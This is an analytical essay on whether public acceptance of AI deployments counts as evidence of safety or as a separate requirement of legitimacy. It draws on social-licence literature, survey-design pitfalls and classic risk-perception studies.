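# Public acceptance of AI: evidence of safety or a separate requirement of legitimacy?

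## What a social licence is and how it differs from regulatory approval

A social licence to operate is the continuing, informal approval that people give to a project or company that affects them. It is separate from any legal permit. The phrase spread through the mining industry in the late 1990s, and academics took it up in earnest around 2014. Since about 2021, consultants and business bodies have applied it to artificial intelligence. Companies and governments now cite public acceptance as a reason to deploy an AI system and public opposition as a reason to stop one.

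Suppose a city council buys an AI system to rank applications for public housing. The system has passed its safety tests and breaks no law, but a careful survey then finds that most residents object to it. They may have noticed a danger that the tests missed. Or they may agree that the system works as described but deny that the council, or the company behind it, has any right to hand such decisions to a machine. Both could be true. More testing would answer a complaint about danger, but not one about the right to deploy the system.

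### Where the term comes from

Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, defines a social licence as the approval that affected people, local communities and other stakeholders give to a project or organisation. Under this definition, the approval must be continuing, so winning it once is not enough, and a company cannot simply assert that it has it. Open protest shows that the licence is missing, but the absence of protest does not show that anyone has granted it, because people who stay quiet may never have heard of the project. Vanclay also holds that the idea is only a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it, which makes it difficult to cite as evidence.

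For regulatory approval, a public authority issues a permit on a known date, with written conditions and usually some route of appeal. No office issues a social licence. Its terms are unwritten and differ from place to place, and people can withdraw it without notice.

Most accounts credit the phrase "social licence" to Jim Cooney, then an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome. In 1996, waste from a mine that Placer Dome ran on the Philippine island of Marinduque escaped into a river. At a World Bank meeting in March 1997, Cooney argued that a mining company needed both a legal licence from the government and an unwritten one from local communities, without which a project risked conflict, delay or worse (Thomson, 2019, *The social license to operate*). Cooney (2017) gives the same origin in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*.

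The credit is wrong, because Vanclay searched scholarly databases and newspaper archives and found three uses of the exact phrase from 1996: a doctoral thesis on education, which described colleges as having "something like a social license to operate", a June speech by a Shell director, and an August newspaper report in which the head of National Australia Bank worried that banks could easily lose theirs. All three used the phrase in passing, as if the audience already knew it. The shorter "licence to operate", with the same meaning, appears 14 times in the 1995 report of a Royal Society of Arts inquiry into the future of British companies. The inquiry's director told Vanclay that he got the idea in 1992 from a former BP executive, who described it as common in the extractive industries. Who coined the full phrase remains unknown.

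The early users of the term were largely executives in oil, banking, chemicals and forestry who were concerned with their companies' freedom to act. When managers at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel could not find a definition in the late 1990s, they wrote their own, "meeting social expectations beyond the law". In this usage, a company without a social licence should expect blockades, lawsuits and delay, whether or not its critics are right. That is a good reason for a company to care about public acceptance, but it leaves open whether the project is dangerous and whether the company ought to stop. Twenty years later, Cooney noted that opponents of mining had come to invoke the licence as an inviolable principle, a much stronger claim than the industry's original one.

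### The legal, social and economic licences

The most influential analysis is *Social License and Environment Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002), which draws on interviews with managers, regulators and activists connected with 14 pulp mills in four countries. It found that many mills cut pollution further than their permits required, and it describes a company as operating under three licences at once. The legal licence consists of permits and statutory duties. The social licence is the expectations of neighbours, campaign groups and the wider public. The economic licence is what investors, lenders and customers will tolerate, which mostly means adequate profit.

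A company can lose any one of these licences while keeping the others. In 1995 Shell had the British government's permission to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic, but public anger at the plan reduced its sales and damaged its reputation. Champion, an American paper company, lost its economic licence. It spent $330 million on its mill in Canton, North Carolina, and cut emissions of chlorinated compounds far below the level that federal rules would eventually require. Pulp prices then fell while the mill had much higher capital costs than its competitors, and Champion sold it in 1999. Cases where only the legal licence is missing are harder to find in the study. The nearest is a manager's account of a toxic-waste site where the government would not approve the company's clean-up plan. Local environmental groups sided with the company, and their pressure led the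 regulators to settle.

That last case also shows why the licences are not independent of one another. Gunningham and colleagues found that people outside a company have no formal means of enforcing a social licence, so they work through the other two, by organising boycotts or by pressing politicians and regulators. The law can in turn give residents more influence over a company, through a right to object or to see a factory's emissions data. One Australian regulator appeared to prosecute a mill for its smell only when enough neighbours had complained. Where regulators behave like that, a clean legal record partly reflects a lack of complaints, so regulatory approval and public acceptance are not separate pieces of evidence that a project is sound.

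### How the term reached AI

Consultants brought the idea to AI. Candelon, di Carlo and Mills (2021), in *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’*, told managers that companies had a legal right to use AI but not, by default, a social one. Candelon, Charme di Carlo and Mills (2022), in *Why AI Needs a Social License*, written for Boston Consulting Group, adopted the scheme of legal, economic and social licences. They define a company as having a social licence for AI when people in the places where it does business broadly agree that it may rightly use the technology for a given purpose. One of their examples is Clearview AI, which built a facial-recognition database from more than three billion images gathered online. They think its software could have helped with contact tracing in the COVID-19 pandemic, but that anger at how the firm had collected the images kept it from being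 used. Deloitte and CSIRO's undated report *A moral license for AI* draws a direct parallel with mining. It opens with three friends in New South Wales who saw a drilling rig go up across their valley and helped to start a movement against coal seam gas, then argues that people may reject a lawful and profitable AI system even when they stand to benefit from it.

The term became less specific when it moved from mining to AI. It is fairly clear that a mine needs the approval of the people who live near it, but a hiring algorithm has no local community. Where the mining executives had referred to the local community, Candelon and colleagues refer to "society", a term broad enough to let a company choose whose approval counts. Their list of people a company should consult includes its own shareholders, who belonged to the economic licence in the older scheme.

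By March 2026, the phrase was again being applied to physical sites. In *Why AI and data centre growth risks stalling without a social licence*, a World Economic Forum article, Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes apply it to data centres, where nearby residents object to electricity prices, water use and strain on the grid. They draw the usual contrast with regulatory approval, that no statute grants a social licence, and call the licence a prerequisite for further growth. They also quote Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, on the industry's need to earn "the social permission to consume energy". Cooney made the same argument about mines in 1997. Oleszczuk and Greene-Dewasmes estimate that opposition blocked or delayed $98 billion of American projects, which is evidence that opposition is costly but not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

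### Acceptance, acceptability and legitimacy

The fact that people object to a technology does not by itself show that it should be stopped, and philosophers distinguish the two claims. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) uses "social acceptance" for the fact that a community accepts or merely tolerates a technology, and "ethical acceptability" for the outcome of moral reflection on it. A survey can establish acceptance but not acceptability, because people may accept something they ought to refuse.

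Taebi's clearest case comes from Louisiana, where a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility". Some did, but the company never told them that the plant would enrich uranium or gave them any numerical estimate of the risk. It also consulted communities at some distance from the site but not those closest to it, so the acceptance it gained was uninformed and came from the wrong people.

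Some difficulties would remain even with better information. Payments to a host community can be fair compensation or a bribe. Future generations will live with nuclear waste but cannot be asked about it. Taebi considers a repository shared by several countries, which might well be safer than many national ones because the planners could pick the best geology. If the host agreed mainly because it was poor, something would still be wrong with the project, even though it would be comparatively safe and accepted.

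Political philosophers draw a parallel distinction about power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a regime is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if the people under it believe in its right to rule. It is legitimate in the normative sense if its power is justified. Descriptive legitimacy is more plainly called perceived legitimacy. Both kinds of legitimacy apply to whoever decides to deploy a system, whereas acceptance and acceptability apply to the system itself.

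| | What people in fact think | What is right, whatever people think |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Public acceptance | Acceptability |
| The power to deploy it | Perceived legitimacy | Normative legitimacy |

An AI system can be safe without being legitimate. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state that imposes a just social order in an improper way is just but illegitimate. A safe AI system that a company forces on people who had no say would be a close analogue. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes the corresponding point about whether people believe a system is legitimate. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis, because people ask who set the rules and by what right, as well as whether the outputs are good. Abiri's evidence is social media, where platforms greatly widened access to speech while the public grew steadily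 less willing to let a few firms govern it.

The columns are harder to separate than the table suggests. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. On that view, public opinion supplies the standards for judging legitimacy but does not settle whether they are met, so a company could have excellent approval ratings and still fail by its users' own standards.

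### Two readings of public acceptance

There are, then, two quite different things that someone might mean by citing public acceptance or opposition in an argument about AI.

On the signal reading, acceptance is evidence about danger. This is an empirical claim, and its content is a simple piece of probability. The odds that a system is dangerous, once the public has objected, equal the earlier odds multiplied by

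P(objection | dangerous) ÷ P(objection | safe).

If people object to dangerous and safe systems equally often, their objection is not evidence of danger. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in ten is dangerous, and that the public objects to 70% of the dangerous systems and 60% of the safe ones. An objection then raises the probability of danger only from 10% to about 11%. If the public objects to only 10% of the safe systems, an objection raises it to about 44%. The value of public opinion as evidence of safety therefore depends on how well it has tracked measured risk, and past technologies offer a good deal of evidence on that.

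If public acceptance is a separate requirement of legitimacy, deploying a system without the acceptance of the people it affects is wrong, or at least exceeds the deployer's authority, even if the system is safe. This is a moral claim, so evidence about accident rates cannot refute it. Defending it requires an argument that people's actual consent affects whether a power is rightful, which some philosophers deny. Joseph Raz, for example, held that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves.

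Readers of John Locke have long had a similar dispute about consent. Locke wrote that nobody can come under the political power of another without consent. Most readers take consent to be a condition of legitimate government. On another interpretation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Hanna Pitkin, a lack of consent is only a sign that a government is illegitimate for some other reason.

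Public acceptance can be treated as both evidence of safety and a separate requirement of legitimacy. Taebi gives three reasons for counting the opinions of the people a technology affects. Two support the requirement reading, since people have a moral right to be informed of a risk and to consent to it, and a democracy should respect a plurality of values. The third supports the evidence reading, because affected people have local knowledge that experts lack. The same objection can matter on both readings, and someone who rejects one can still accept the other.

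The two readings call for different handling of the same survey. If one resident who used to process applications points out that the housing system misreads disability claims, that objection may be better evidence about safety than a thousand unexplained ones, because its value as evidence depends on what the objector knows. Under the requirement reading, it counts as one person's objection. That reading is concerned with how many people object, who they are and whether they had a fair chance to be heard, and it matters very little whether they can explain how the software works. Making acceptance a requirement can also weaken it as evidence. Once deployment depends on acceptance, a company has a strong motive to produce the appearance of it, which is worth much less as evidence of safety.

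One way to tell which reading somebody holds is to ask whether the council would still have to answer the residents' objection if it knew the exact risk and the risk was very low. It would on the requirement reading, but not on the signal reading, because there the objection could only be evidence about a risk the council already knows.

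## How to measure whether the public accepts an AI deployment

Measuring whether the public accepts an AI deployment requires naming the deployment, deciding whose acceptance counts, choosing a measure, and stating in advance what result would count as refusal. A company that cites public acceptance is making a factual claim that other people need some way to check, which is a reason to measure acceptance even though Vanclay objects to measuring a social licence at all. That objection is still a fair warning against reducing a whole relationship to one score.

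### Naming the deployment and the public

People's attitudes to AI depend on what it is used for. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on health insurance claims. 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable.

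*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, seems to differ from Pew on diagnosis. It gives diagnosis as an example of a use that people tend to support, because the AI adds to what a doctor can do. It found that people are more sceptical when AI replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The two findings may be compatible, since Pew's respondents mostly objected to AI working without human oversight. A survey about the council's housing system should therefore say whether a caseworker can overrule the ranking and what an applicant can do about a mistake, so that respondents don't each imagine a different system.

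Choosing which public to survey is harder. The housing system affects applicants, the caseworkers whose work it changes, the residents who pay for it, and perhaps people who live beside the data centre that runs it. When a company releases a frontier AI model worldwide, people abroad may bear some of the risk, and a poll of one country's voters leaves them out. *Social License to Operate in the Aquaculture Industry* (Whitmore, Cutler and Thunberg, 2022) distinguishes communities of place, such as the town next to a fish farm, from communities of practice, whose members live further away but have an interest in the project. In one dispute it describes, holidaymakers valued a stretch of coast for its peace and quiet, while locals valued it for industry. A survey of only one group would have misrepresented the other.

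Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, found that researchers still dispute which groups have to accept a project and how to weigh their views when they conflict. They note that some companies define the relevant public locally because a local dispute is easier to control. An AI company could similarly narrow the public by polling only its users. Ho (2023), in *Social License and Nonmarket Strategies Based on Social Contract Theory*, also notes that managers often treat local communities as secondary because those communities matter less to profits.

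Whom to ask also depends on whether acceptance is meant as evidence of safety or as a requirement of legitimacy. A dozen caseworkers may be the best people to ask about danger, but a measure of legitimacy has to cover everyone subject to the council's power.

### The Thomson-Boutilier levels and scale

Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, two consultants to the mining industry, developed the best-known scale for grading a social licence, which has four levels. At the lowest, the community withholds or withdraws the licence. The next two are acceptance and approval. At the highest, called identification or co-ownership, people regard the project as partly their own and defend it against critics.

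To reach each higher level, a project has to cross a boundary, first of legitimacy, then of credibility and finally of trust. *Communication strategies of the Cañariaco Project and the Environmental Perception of Citizens*, a study of a mining project in Peru, defines all three. Legitimacy is the perception that an activity is appropriate and respects shared norms, so the term here means perceived rather than normative legitimacy. Credibility requires a match between words and actions. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does.

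In the housing case, residents would reach acceptance if they thought the council had followed proper rules in buying the system, even if they disliked the system itself. They would reach approval if the council promised that a caseworker would check every rejection and then visibly kept that promise. At the top level, identification, they would defend the system when outsiders attacked it. Thomson and Boutilier regard this level as the best for everyone, but it could make safety harder to assess, because people who feel that a system is theirs may be slow to report its faults.

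Turning the levels into a survey proved difficult. In *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, Boutilier and Thomson describe how representatives of stakeholder groups around a Bolivian mine rated about two dozen statements on a five-point scale of agreement. The total score matched the support or opposition that the same people expressed in their own words. But the sub-scales for the separate levels did not work. If the levels are cumulative, nobody should score high on trust and low on legitimacy, and the answers did not follow that pattern. A later version with 15 statements produced four factors that fit a cumulative order, though the result led Boutilier and Thomson to modify their model. In 2022, Whitmore and colleagues still considered the cumulative model unvalidated.

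The total score has held up better than the levels. Boutilier, Black and Thomson (2012) tested versions of the scale in Australia, Bolivia, Mexico and the United States, and Boutilier (2017), in *A Measure of the Social License to Operate*, reduced it to 12 statements that measure one thing consistently. The 12 statements rest on 2,152 interviews from 23 studies in 11 countries, according to Whitmore and colleagues. With the council in place of the company, four of them would read:

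- The council listens to us.
- The council shares decision-making on matters that affect us.
- The council treats everyone fairly.
- The presence of the council's system is a benefit.

If each of the 12 answers scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the total runs from 12 to 60 and the average from 1 to 5. Consider a resident who gives a 4 to six statements about benefits and good relations and a 2 to six about being heard and treated fairly. The total is 36 and the average is 3, the same as for a neighbour who has no opinion and answers 3 to every statement. An analyst who reports only the total will miss the first resident's grievance about not being heard or treated fairly.

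None of the 12 statements mentions danger or harm. A high score is therefore evidence that people feel respected and expect to gain, which bears on perceived legitimacy but is very little evidence of whether the system works. The scale's purpose helps explain the omission. Boutilier and colleagues equate measuring the licence with measuring the "socio-political risks and opportunities presented by stakeholders", meaning the trouble that people might cause for the mine rather than harm the mine might do to them.

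A simpler method is to ask people directly. In a much-cited 2014 study of mining, Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang asked respondents how far they accepted and approved of a company, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much so"). A later version asked whether people would tolerate, accept, approve of or embrace it. It is unclear whether the direct questions and the 12 statements measure the same thing, so Whitmore and colleagues want a study that gives both to the same people. For an AI deployment, it would make sense to use the direct questions to find out whether people accept the system and the 12 statements to help explain why.

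### Use, purchases, complaints, votes and protest

Companies often prefer to cite people's behaviour, especially how widely a system is used. Use is evidence of approval only to the extent that people who approve of a system use it more than people who do not. If everyone who needs public housing has to go through the council's system, supporters and opponents use it at the same rate, so even 100% use is no evidence of how many people approve. But if 70% of the people who approve of a free chatbot use it, and 20% of those who disapprove do, learning that somebody uses it multiplies the odds that they approve by 3.5.

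Most AI deployments fall between these cases. An employee can refuse the company's AI tools but may lose the job, and a student can do without a chatbot but will compete with classmates who use one. When an insurer uses AI to decide claims, the patient is not a user. The council could get better evidence by offering applicants a route that involves only a caseworker, with no delay or penalty, and counting how many choose it.

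People can choose to use AI and still disapprove of it. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,519 American adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be for society and for them personally. On a five-point scale, 48.6% chose one of the two highest ratings for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Someone who sees a high risk to society but little to themselves could use a chatbot every day and still object to its spread. Biały and colleagues define "acceptance" as willingness to use AI, so a study that reports high acceptance in this sense may not show that people think it was right to deploy the system.

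Purchases are better evidence of acceptance when people can easily buy something else. Whitmore and colleagues recount that after investigators traced a 2008 salmonella outbreak to a single American firm, Peanut Corporation of America, demand for peanuts fell so sharply that the country's growers lost $225 million. Consumers had clearly withdrawn their acceptance, but because the whole industry lost sales, the figures could not show whom they blamed. For much AI, the buyer is a council, a hospital or an employer. A sale is then evidence of the buyer's approval, but not of approval by the applicants, patients or staff on whom the buyer will use the system.

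Complaints can contain details that surveys lack, such as which applications the system misread, but their number is harder to interpret. An applicant who does not know that software ranked her application cannot complain about it, and an easy online form will attract more complaints than a postal address. A paid campaign can also inflate the count.

A vote has clearer rules. It counts each voter once and can bind the people in charge, but it excludes people without the right to vote, who may include some of the housing applicants. In a general election, AI is also only one of many issues. A referendum on a single AI system avoids that problem, but it gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong objection.

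Protest reveals strong feeling, because protesters give up time and sometimes lose their jobs or liberty. But it also depends on money and organisation. Participants in one study of marine industries said that the loudest and best-resourced group controls the social licence. Stuart and colleagues give equal weight to the opposite case, in which poor, divided or marginalised communities may reject a project completely without visibly affecting it. They add that a project can stop for reasons unconnected with public opinion. So whether a project goes ahead is not proof of what the public thinks of it.

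### How question wording changes the answer

Surveys can reach people who do not protest, but the result may depend on the alternatives the pollster offers. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which argues for stronger regulation of advanced AI, polled 1,007 likely American voters. Asked to choose between local data centres with no AI-specific rules and no data centres at all, 57% chose to ban them and 21% to allow them. When the pollsters then offered data centres with safety rules, transparency requirements and protections for workers, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centres.

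In a third question, both options were data centres, and 73% preferred a regulated one to an unregulated one. The AI Policy Institute writes that more than 70% of Democrats and of Republicans "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures must come from the third question, since only 47% of all voters chose a data centre when they could also refuse one. The third question gave voters no way to refuse, so their preference for one kind of data centre doesn't show that they accept either.

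Agree-or-disagree questions have a different weakness. Some people will agree with almost any reasonable statement. The poll's most striking result, that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, comes from a question of this type, which didn't mention any drawbacks of such a switch. One remedy is to put opposite statements to the same people. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. The two figures add up to 121.2%, so at least 21% of respondents must have agreed with both. Agreeing with both is consistent, but a campaigner on either side could quote only one figure and claim a majority.

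Survey answers also depend on the verb. Residents near energy projects respond differently to "support" than to "accept", since people can accept something merely because they see no way to stop it. A question about the housing system should therefore include refusal and a neutral option among the answers, and state the main drawback of each choice.

### Deciding what counts as refusal

The data-centre poll also shows why the threshold for acceptance has to be set before the results are known, since anyone who sets it afterwards can choose the verdict. When offered regulated data centres, 47% of voters were in favour, 38% were against and 15% were not sure. If acceptance means more support than opposition, the public accepted them. If it means support from more than half, the public did not. If one third of the population is enough to block a project, the public refused them.

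An average score can conceal a refusal altogether. Suppose the council surveys 1,000 residents about the housing system, using the five-point scale, and gets these results:

| Group | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who have not applied for housing | 900 | 3.8 |
| Housing applicants | 100 | 1.6 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.58 |

The overall average is (900 × 3.8 + 100 × 1.6) ÷ 1,000 = 3.58. This is above the midpoint of 3, so the council could truthfully announce that residents approve on average. But the people the system ranks strongly oppose it, with an average of 1.6. If the council gave the two groups equal weight, the average would be 2.7, below the midpoint.

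Weighting all respondents equally means that 900 people whom the system will never rank can approve it on behalf of the 100 applicants it will, while weighting the two groups equally gives each applicant nine times the influence of another resident. It is better to report the groups separately and set a rule for each. The council might state beforehand that an average below 2.5 in any group directly subject to the system will count as refusal, whatever the overall average.

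Such a rule requires surveying enough people in each group. With 100 applicants in a group, the margin of error on a percentage is about ten points either way. If disabled applicants make up 2% of residents, a random sample of 1,000 residents will contain only about 20 of them, too few to support a firm conclusion. The council would need to interview extra people from that group and adjust the overall figures to compensate. It should also count undecided people separately from supporters, because not objecting is different from giving permission.

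### Where attitudes to AI stand

Polls about AI in general cannot establish whether people accept a particular system. With wind power, support has long been higher among the general public than in the communities that developers ask to host turbines. General polls about AI do measure the public attitude that a new deployment will face, which is wary in the United States and Australia.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives Pew's latest American figures. *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, gives the Australian ones.

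| Source | Date and people | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, for Pew | 22–28 June 2026, US adults | How the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel | 52% more concerned than excited, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Whether they are "more excited about the growth of AI, or more concerned about the risks" | 18% excited, 19% neutral, 56% concerned, 6% not sure |
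| Lowy Institute | 2026, Australians | "Weighing up the potential benefits and risks of AI, on balance, do you think" that the benefits or the risks to society are greater | 64% risks, 34% benefits |
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 October 2025, 2,519 US adults | "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" society | 48.6% in the top two of five ratings |

The first two rows compare an advocacy group with a pollster that takes no policy positions. There are reasons to distrust the advocacy poll, since its question presupposes "the risks" and it recruited likely voters from opt-in online panels. Pew's standing panel represents all adults, and Yam and colleagues report a sample of 3,488 for its survey on those June dates. Even so, the two figures for concern are only four points apart, so the advocacy group does not seem to have manufactured its result, at least on general concern.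 The polls differ more in the middle, where 37% chose Pew's option of being equally concerned and excited.

The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Australia, the share who thought that the risks outweighed the benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Australians may have changed their minds more over that period, but the two questions are not equivalent. Lowy offered no middle answer, so ambivalent people had to choose a side, and a small shift in their views could change many of their answers. Lowy's question also does not measure how much risk Australians would tolerate, which a separate survey has investigated.

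American polls contradict one another on age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Eom and colleagues found the reverse for perceived risk to society, with 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 choosing the top two ratings, compared with 44.1% of those aged 65 and over. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, also reports from Pew data that young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The different questions, the different age bands and the restriction to likely voters may explain part of the conflict. Two of the three sources suggest that the young are more pessimistic, but a company could cite the third to claim that young people accept AI.

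Outside these two countries, the broadest recent evidence is Pew's survey of 37 countries. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, reports a mixture of concern and excitement, along with pessimism about jobs and economic inequality. Predictions about what AI will do don't measure whether people accept a particular use of it. Someone may expect AI to eliminate jobs and still welcome it in the local hospital, or expect growth and still object to its use to rank housing applications.

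## Does public acceptance follow measured risk? Evidence from older technologies

For older technologies, public acceptance has followed measured risk only loosely, and fifty years of research on risk perception helps explain why. People tend to rate a technology as riskier when it kills more people, but their ratings also depend on how the deaths happen, and they sometimes accept things they consider very dangerous.

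### Starr and the risks society already tolerates

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate how much risk people would accept from a new technology by looking at how much they already tolerated from old ones. He assumed that society had arrived through trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities, and that this balance would last long enough to guide future decisions. If so, accident records would show how much risk people found acceptable. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences because it infers preferences from what people have done rather than what they say in surveys.

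*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes how Starr estimated each activity's risk of death and its benefit in dollars per person, then plotted one against the other. Voluntary activities lay along one curve, and risks that people cannot easily avoid, such as those of electric power, along another. At the same level of benefit, people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk was roughly proportional to the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would make people willing to accept about eight times the risk.

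Otway and Cohen fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, accepted risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, it rose with roughly the sixth power, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. The two curves cross, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk holds at every level of benefit.

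The involuntary curve originally had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so Starr had placed that point arbitrarily, and Otway and Cohen left it out. The position of electric power was also uncertain. Starr valued its benefit at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how far national income would fall without it, whereas Otway and Cohen used the industry's output and got about $100. Under Starr's cubic rule, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, so the choice of figure could create or remove the entire gap between voluntary and involuntary risk for electric power.

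Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk are important in whether people accept it. They also noted that Starr had properly qualified the figures, but later writers often dropped his caveats.

A more basic limitation of Starr's method is that it assumes the answer to whether acceptance follows risk. If whatever society tolerates is acceptable by definition, no accident record could show that people had accepted too much risk. The records contain deaths but not what people believed about the danger at the time, or whether they had an alternative. For example, Starr observed that more Americans travelled by car as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen replied that disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so people may have travelled more by car because they had become able to afford one.

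### Asking people what they accept

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed 76 people about which risks they found acceptable. All were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, or their husbands. Some rated the risk of dying from each of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, while others rated the benefits to society. Everyone then judged whether the present risk of each was too high, acceptable, or could be higher, and by what factor it would have to change.

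Half of all these judgements were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was acceptable, and 10% that its risk could be higher. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found the right balance. Participants also saw no systematic relationship between an activity's existing risk and its benefit. However, they were willing to accept somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, which gives some support to one part of Starr's view.

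Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. People ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as in the original study, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two. But the share of "should be safer" judgements had fallen from 50% to 25.8%, and acceptance no longer followed even people's own ratings of risk. The last column of the table gives the factor by which an activity would have to become safer to be acceptable. A value of 1 means that the present risk is acceptable, and a value below 1 means that the risk could be higher and still be acceptable.

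| Activity or technology | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Times safer it would have to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 26 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 58 | 2.5 |
| Smoking | 56 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 60 | 7.9 |
| Pesticides | 31 | 32 | 0.7 |
| Skiing | 29 | 21 | 12.1 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 70 | 1.6 |

People rated handguns as the riskiest of the 30 items and smoking as the least beneficial, yet on average they wanted hardly any reduction in the risk of either. In 1978, by contrast, people wanted larger reductions for the activities they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups.

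I would not put much weight on any single row of this table. Only 33 people produced the figures in the last column, and they disagreed a good deal. The averages are also geometric means, so if one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept ten times the risk, their answers average to 1. For a subject as divisive as handguns, a factor near 1 may reflect opposing views that cancel out rather than general acceptance.

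The fall in "should be safer" judgements could reflect a difference in who was asked or a change in the risks themselves. The 1978 team described Oregon's League members as liberal and environmentally minded, and they may have set a stricter standard than the later sample. Several of the risks had also declined. The share of American adults who smoked fell from 34% in 1978 to 19% in 2011, and firearm deaths fell from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011.

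If opinion follows risk over time, attitudes should soften towards technologies that become safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber found some signs of this, though they warn that both samples were too small for a statistical comparison. Commercial aviation had far fewer accidents than in the 1970s, and people dreaded it less. Spray cans and pesticides seemed more familiar after governments tightened the rules on both. Vaccination had also become safer and more effective since 1978, but people in 2013 saw it as more dreadful and less well understood.

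### Lay and expert rankings

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, compared the League members with students, members of the Active Club, and experts. It also compared each group's ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the 30 activities.

Lay ratings tracked measured risk, but much less closely than the experts' ratings did. The correlation with annual deaths was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with annual deaths accounts for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% of the variation in the lay ratings.

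Nuclear power produced one of the sharpest disagreements. League members and students ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 items and the Active Club ranked it eighth, while the experts judged it much less risky. The experts rated X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did, so fear of radiation alone does not explain the lay rankings. The experts also gave higher ratings to surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power, which cause deaths that rarely make people think of a dangerous technology.

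The 0.92 correlation between the experts' risk ratings and the death figures partly reflects a choice of definition, because Slovic and colleagues concluded that the experts treated "risk" as another word for annual deaths. For nuclear power, there were few deaths to count, so the figures were inferences about processes that nobody fully understood, and an expert could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the danger.

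### Dread, unfamiliarity and what death rates omit

To find out what else lay people had in mind, the researchers asked them to rate each activity on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds such groupings, to reduce the nine characteristics to two factors.

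One of the two is dread, which in the 2013 data is high for risks that are catastrophic, uncontrollable, likely to be fatal, involuntary and frightening at a gut level. The other is unfamiliarity, which researchers usually call "unknown risk". It covers dangers that are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by scientists or by the people exposed to them. In 1979 nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on all nine characteristics.

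Dread predicts people's views of a hazard better than unfamiliarity does. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that the more people dread a hazard, the riskier they consider it and the more strictly they want governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity has a less consistent effect. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, people gave higher risk ratings to newer technologies, but lower ratings to technologies when the people exposed to them did not understand the dangers. Overall, the unfamiliarity factor was associated with lower perceived risk. People may therefore worry too little about dangers that are poorly understood.

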